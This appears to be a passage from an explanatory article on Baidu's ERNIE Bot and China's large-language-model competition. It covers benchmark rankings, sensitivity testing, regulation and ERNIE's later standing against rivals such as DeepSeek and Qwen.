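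ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* reports that SuperCLUE, a Chinese project that had been ranking models for about a year by April 2024, used four models as evaluators and reviewed their verdicts on 100 random questions by hand. The evaluators were 93.8 per cent reliable on average. That is good enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but the remaining errors could easily change the order of two models a point apart.

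The best support for Li came from a 2024 comparison by the University of Hong Kong's business school, *China-U.S. Competition in Large Language Models*. It ranked ERNIE Bot 4 first in Chinese, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model that Li said he had matched. In English, ERNIE Bot 4 was the best Chinese model but fifth overall, behind GPT-4 and slightly above Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The English ranking calls for some caution, since it also placed Meta's Llama 2 above GPT-4, which few users of both would have done. Still, the large difference between the two languages suggests that Li was roughly right about Chinese and wrong about "general capabilities".

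Such rankings are also a poor guide to how models handle politically sensitive subjects. For ChinaTalk's *GPT-4 vs China’s Top LLM*, testers asked several models about workers' rights in China. ERNIE gave a positive account, while two other Chinese models, Kimi and ChatGLM, refused to answer. But GPT-4 was almost as positive as ERNIE when the testers asked in Chinese, and it cited only state media and government sources. It mentioned protests and weak enforcement of labour law only after they asked for a balanced answer based on international sources. When they asked in English, its tone was more reserved from the start. State censorship of the Chinese internet probably affects American models too, through the Chinese text they are trained on.

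### The war of a hundred models

Baidu soon had many domestic competitors. By late May 2023, Chinese developers had built at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters each, according to a research institute's count in Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (2023). More than 14 provincial regions had contributed. By November there were over 100 models, and the industry spoke of a "war of a hundred models". 沈 described internet veterans returning to compete, including Kai-Fu Lee of Sinovation Ventures and Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search engine Sogou.

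These counts are a weak measure of progress because the threshold of a billion parameters was less than 1 per cent of the size of GPT-3, which was already three years old. The count has since grown without becoming more informative, reaching 1,509 of 3,755 models worldwide by July 2025, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Tops Global AI Model Count with Over 1,500 Large Models Released* (2025).

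In *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, published on the technology site TMTPost in June 2023, 林 (2023) accused Chinese companies of building models with PowerPoint while struggling to find uses for them. 林 wrote that the models were all similar and had got no further than launch events, while OpenAI already had a commercial product and most of the users.

The description was mostly fair, but the companies were not free to open their chatbots to everyone. China's rules for generative AI took effect only on 15 August 2023, and the authorities cleared the first group of chatbots for general release at the end of that month. Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to the public on 31 August, more than five months after presenting it. Clearance meant that a chatbot met the state's requirements, including those on content, but did not indicate that anyone would pay for it.

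Baidu could point to some business use. Its chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, said that it had built 11 industry-specific models with partners in fields such as energy, finance and manufacturing. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how much the partners gained. By November, Li was making a complaint similar to Lin's. Fortune (2023) reported that he called the rush to build foundation models a waste of resources and wanted more attention for applications. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since Baidu already had a foundation model and would benefit if others built on it. But the argument is sound, because a hundred companies that each train a similar model pay for much the same computation a hundred times.

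### ERNIE's later record

ERNIE's standing among Chinese models has slipped since early 2024. In a later HKU test that included GPT-5, ByteDance's Doubao led the Chinese models in reasoning about images and text together. HKU Business School placed the best Chinese models in the world's top group for that skill, but American models kept a clear lead on harder, olympiad-style problems. Kai-Fu Lee argued in a *Financial Times* column that Chinese developers could now compete with the best American ones, using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as his main examples. He mentioned Baidu only in a list of companies that let users download their leading models. Baidu was also not among the four companies that ChinaTalk named at the January 2026 summit of Chinese developers.

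Baidu is still competing. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* describes ERNIE 5, a giant model that generates several kinds of media directly. Baidu kept that model proprietary but published the weights of a much smaller one, which outperformed competitors at understanding documents and reasoning about pictures. ERNIE's exact rank in 2026 is unclear, but it is no longer the leading Chinese model.

The investors and commentators who dismissed ERNIE Bot in March 2023 were too pessimistic, since it led a serious test in Chinese a year later. Xin's judgement has proved more accurate, especially his view that China was closer to the frontier in language models than in chips. Hardly anyone that spring foresaw that the strongest Chinese challengers would come from other companies, including DeepSeek, which did not yet exist when Li gave his presentation.
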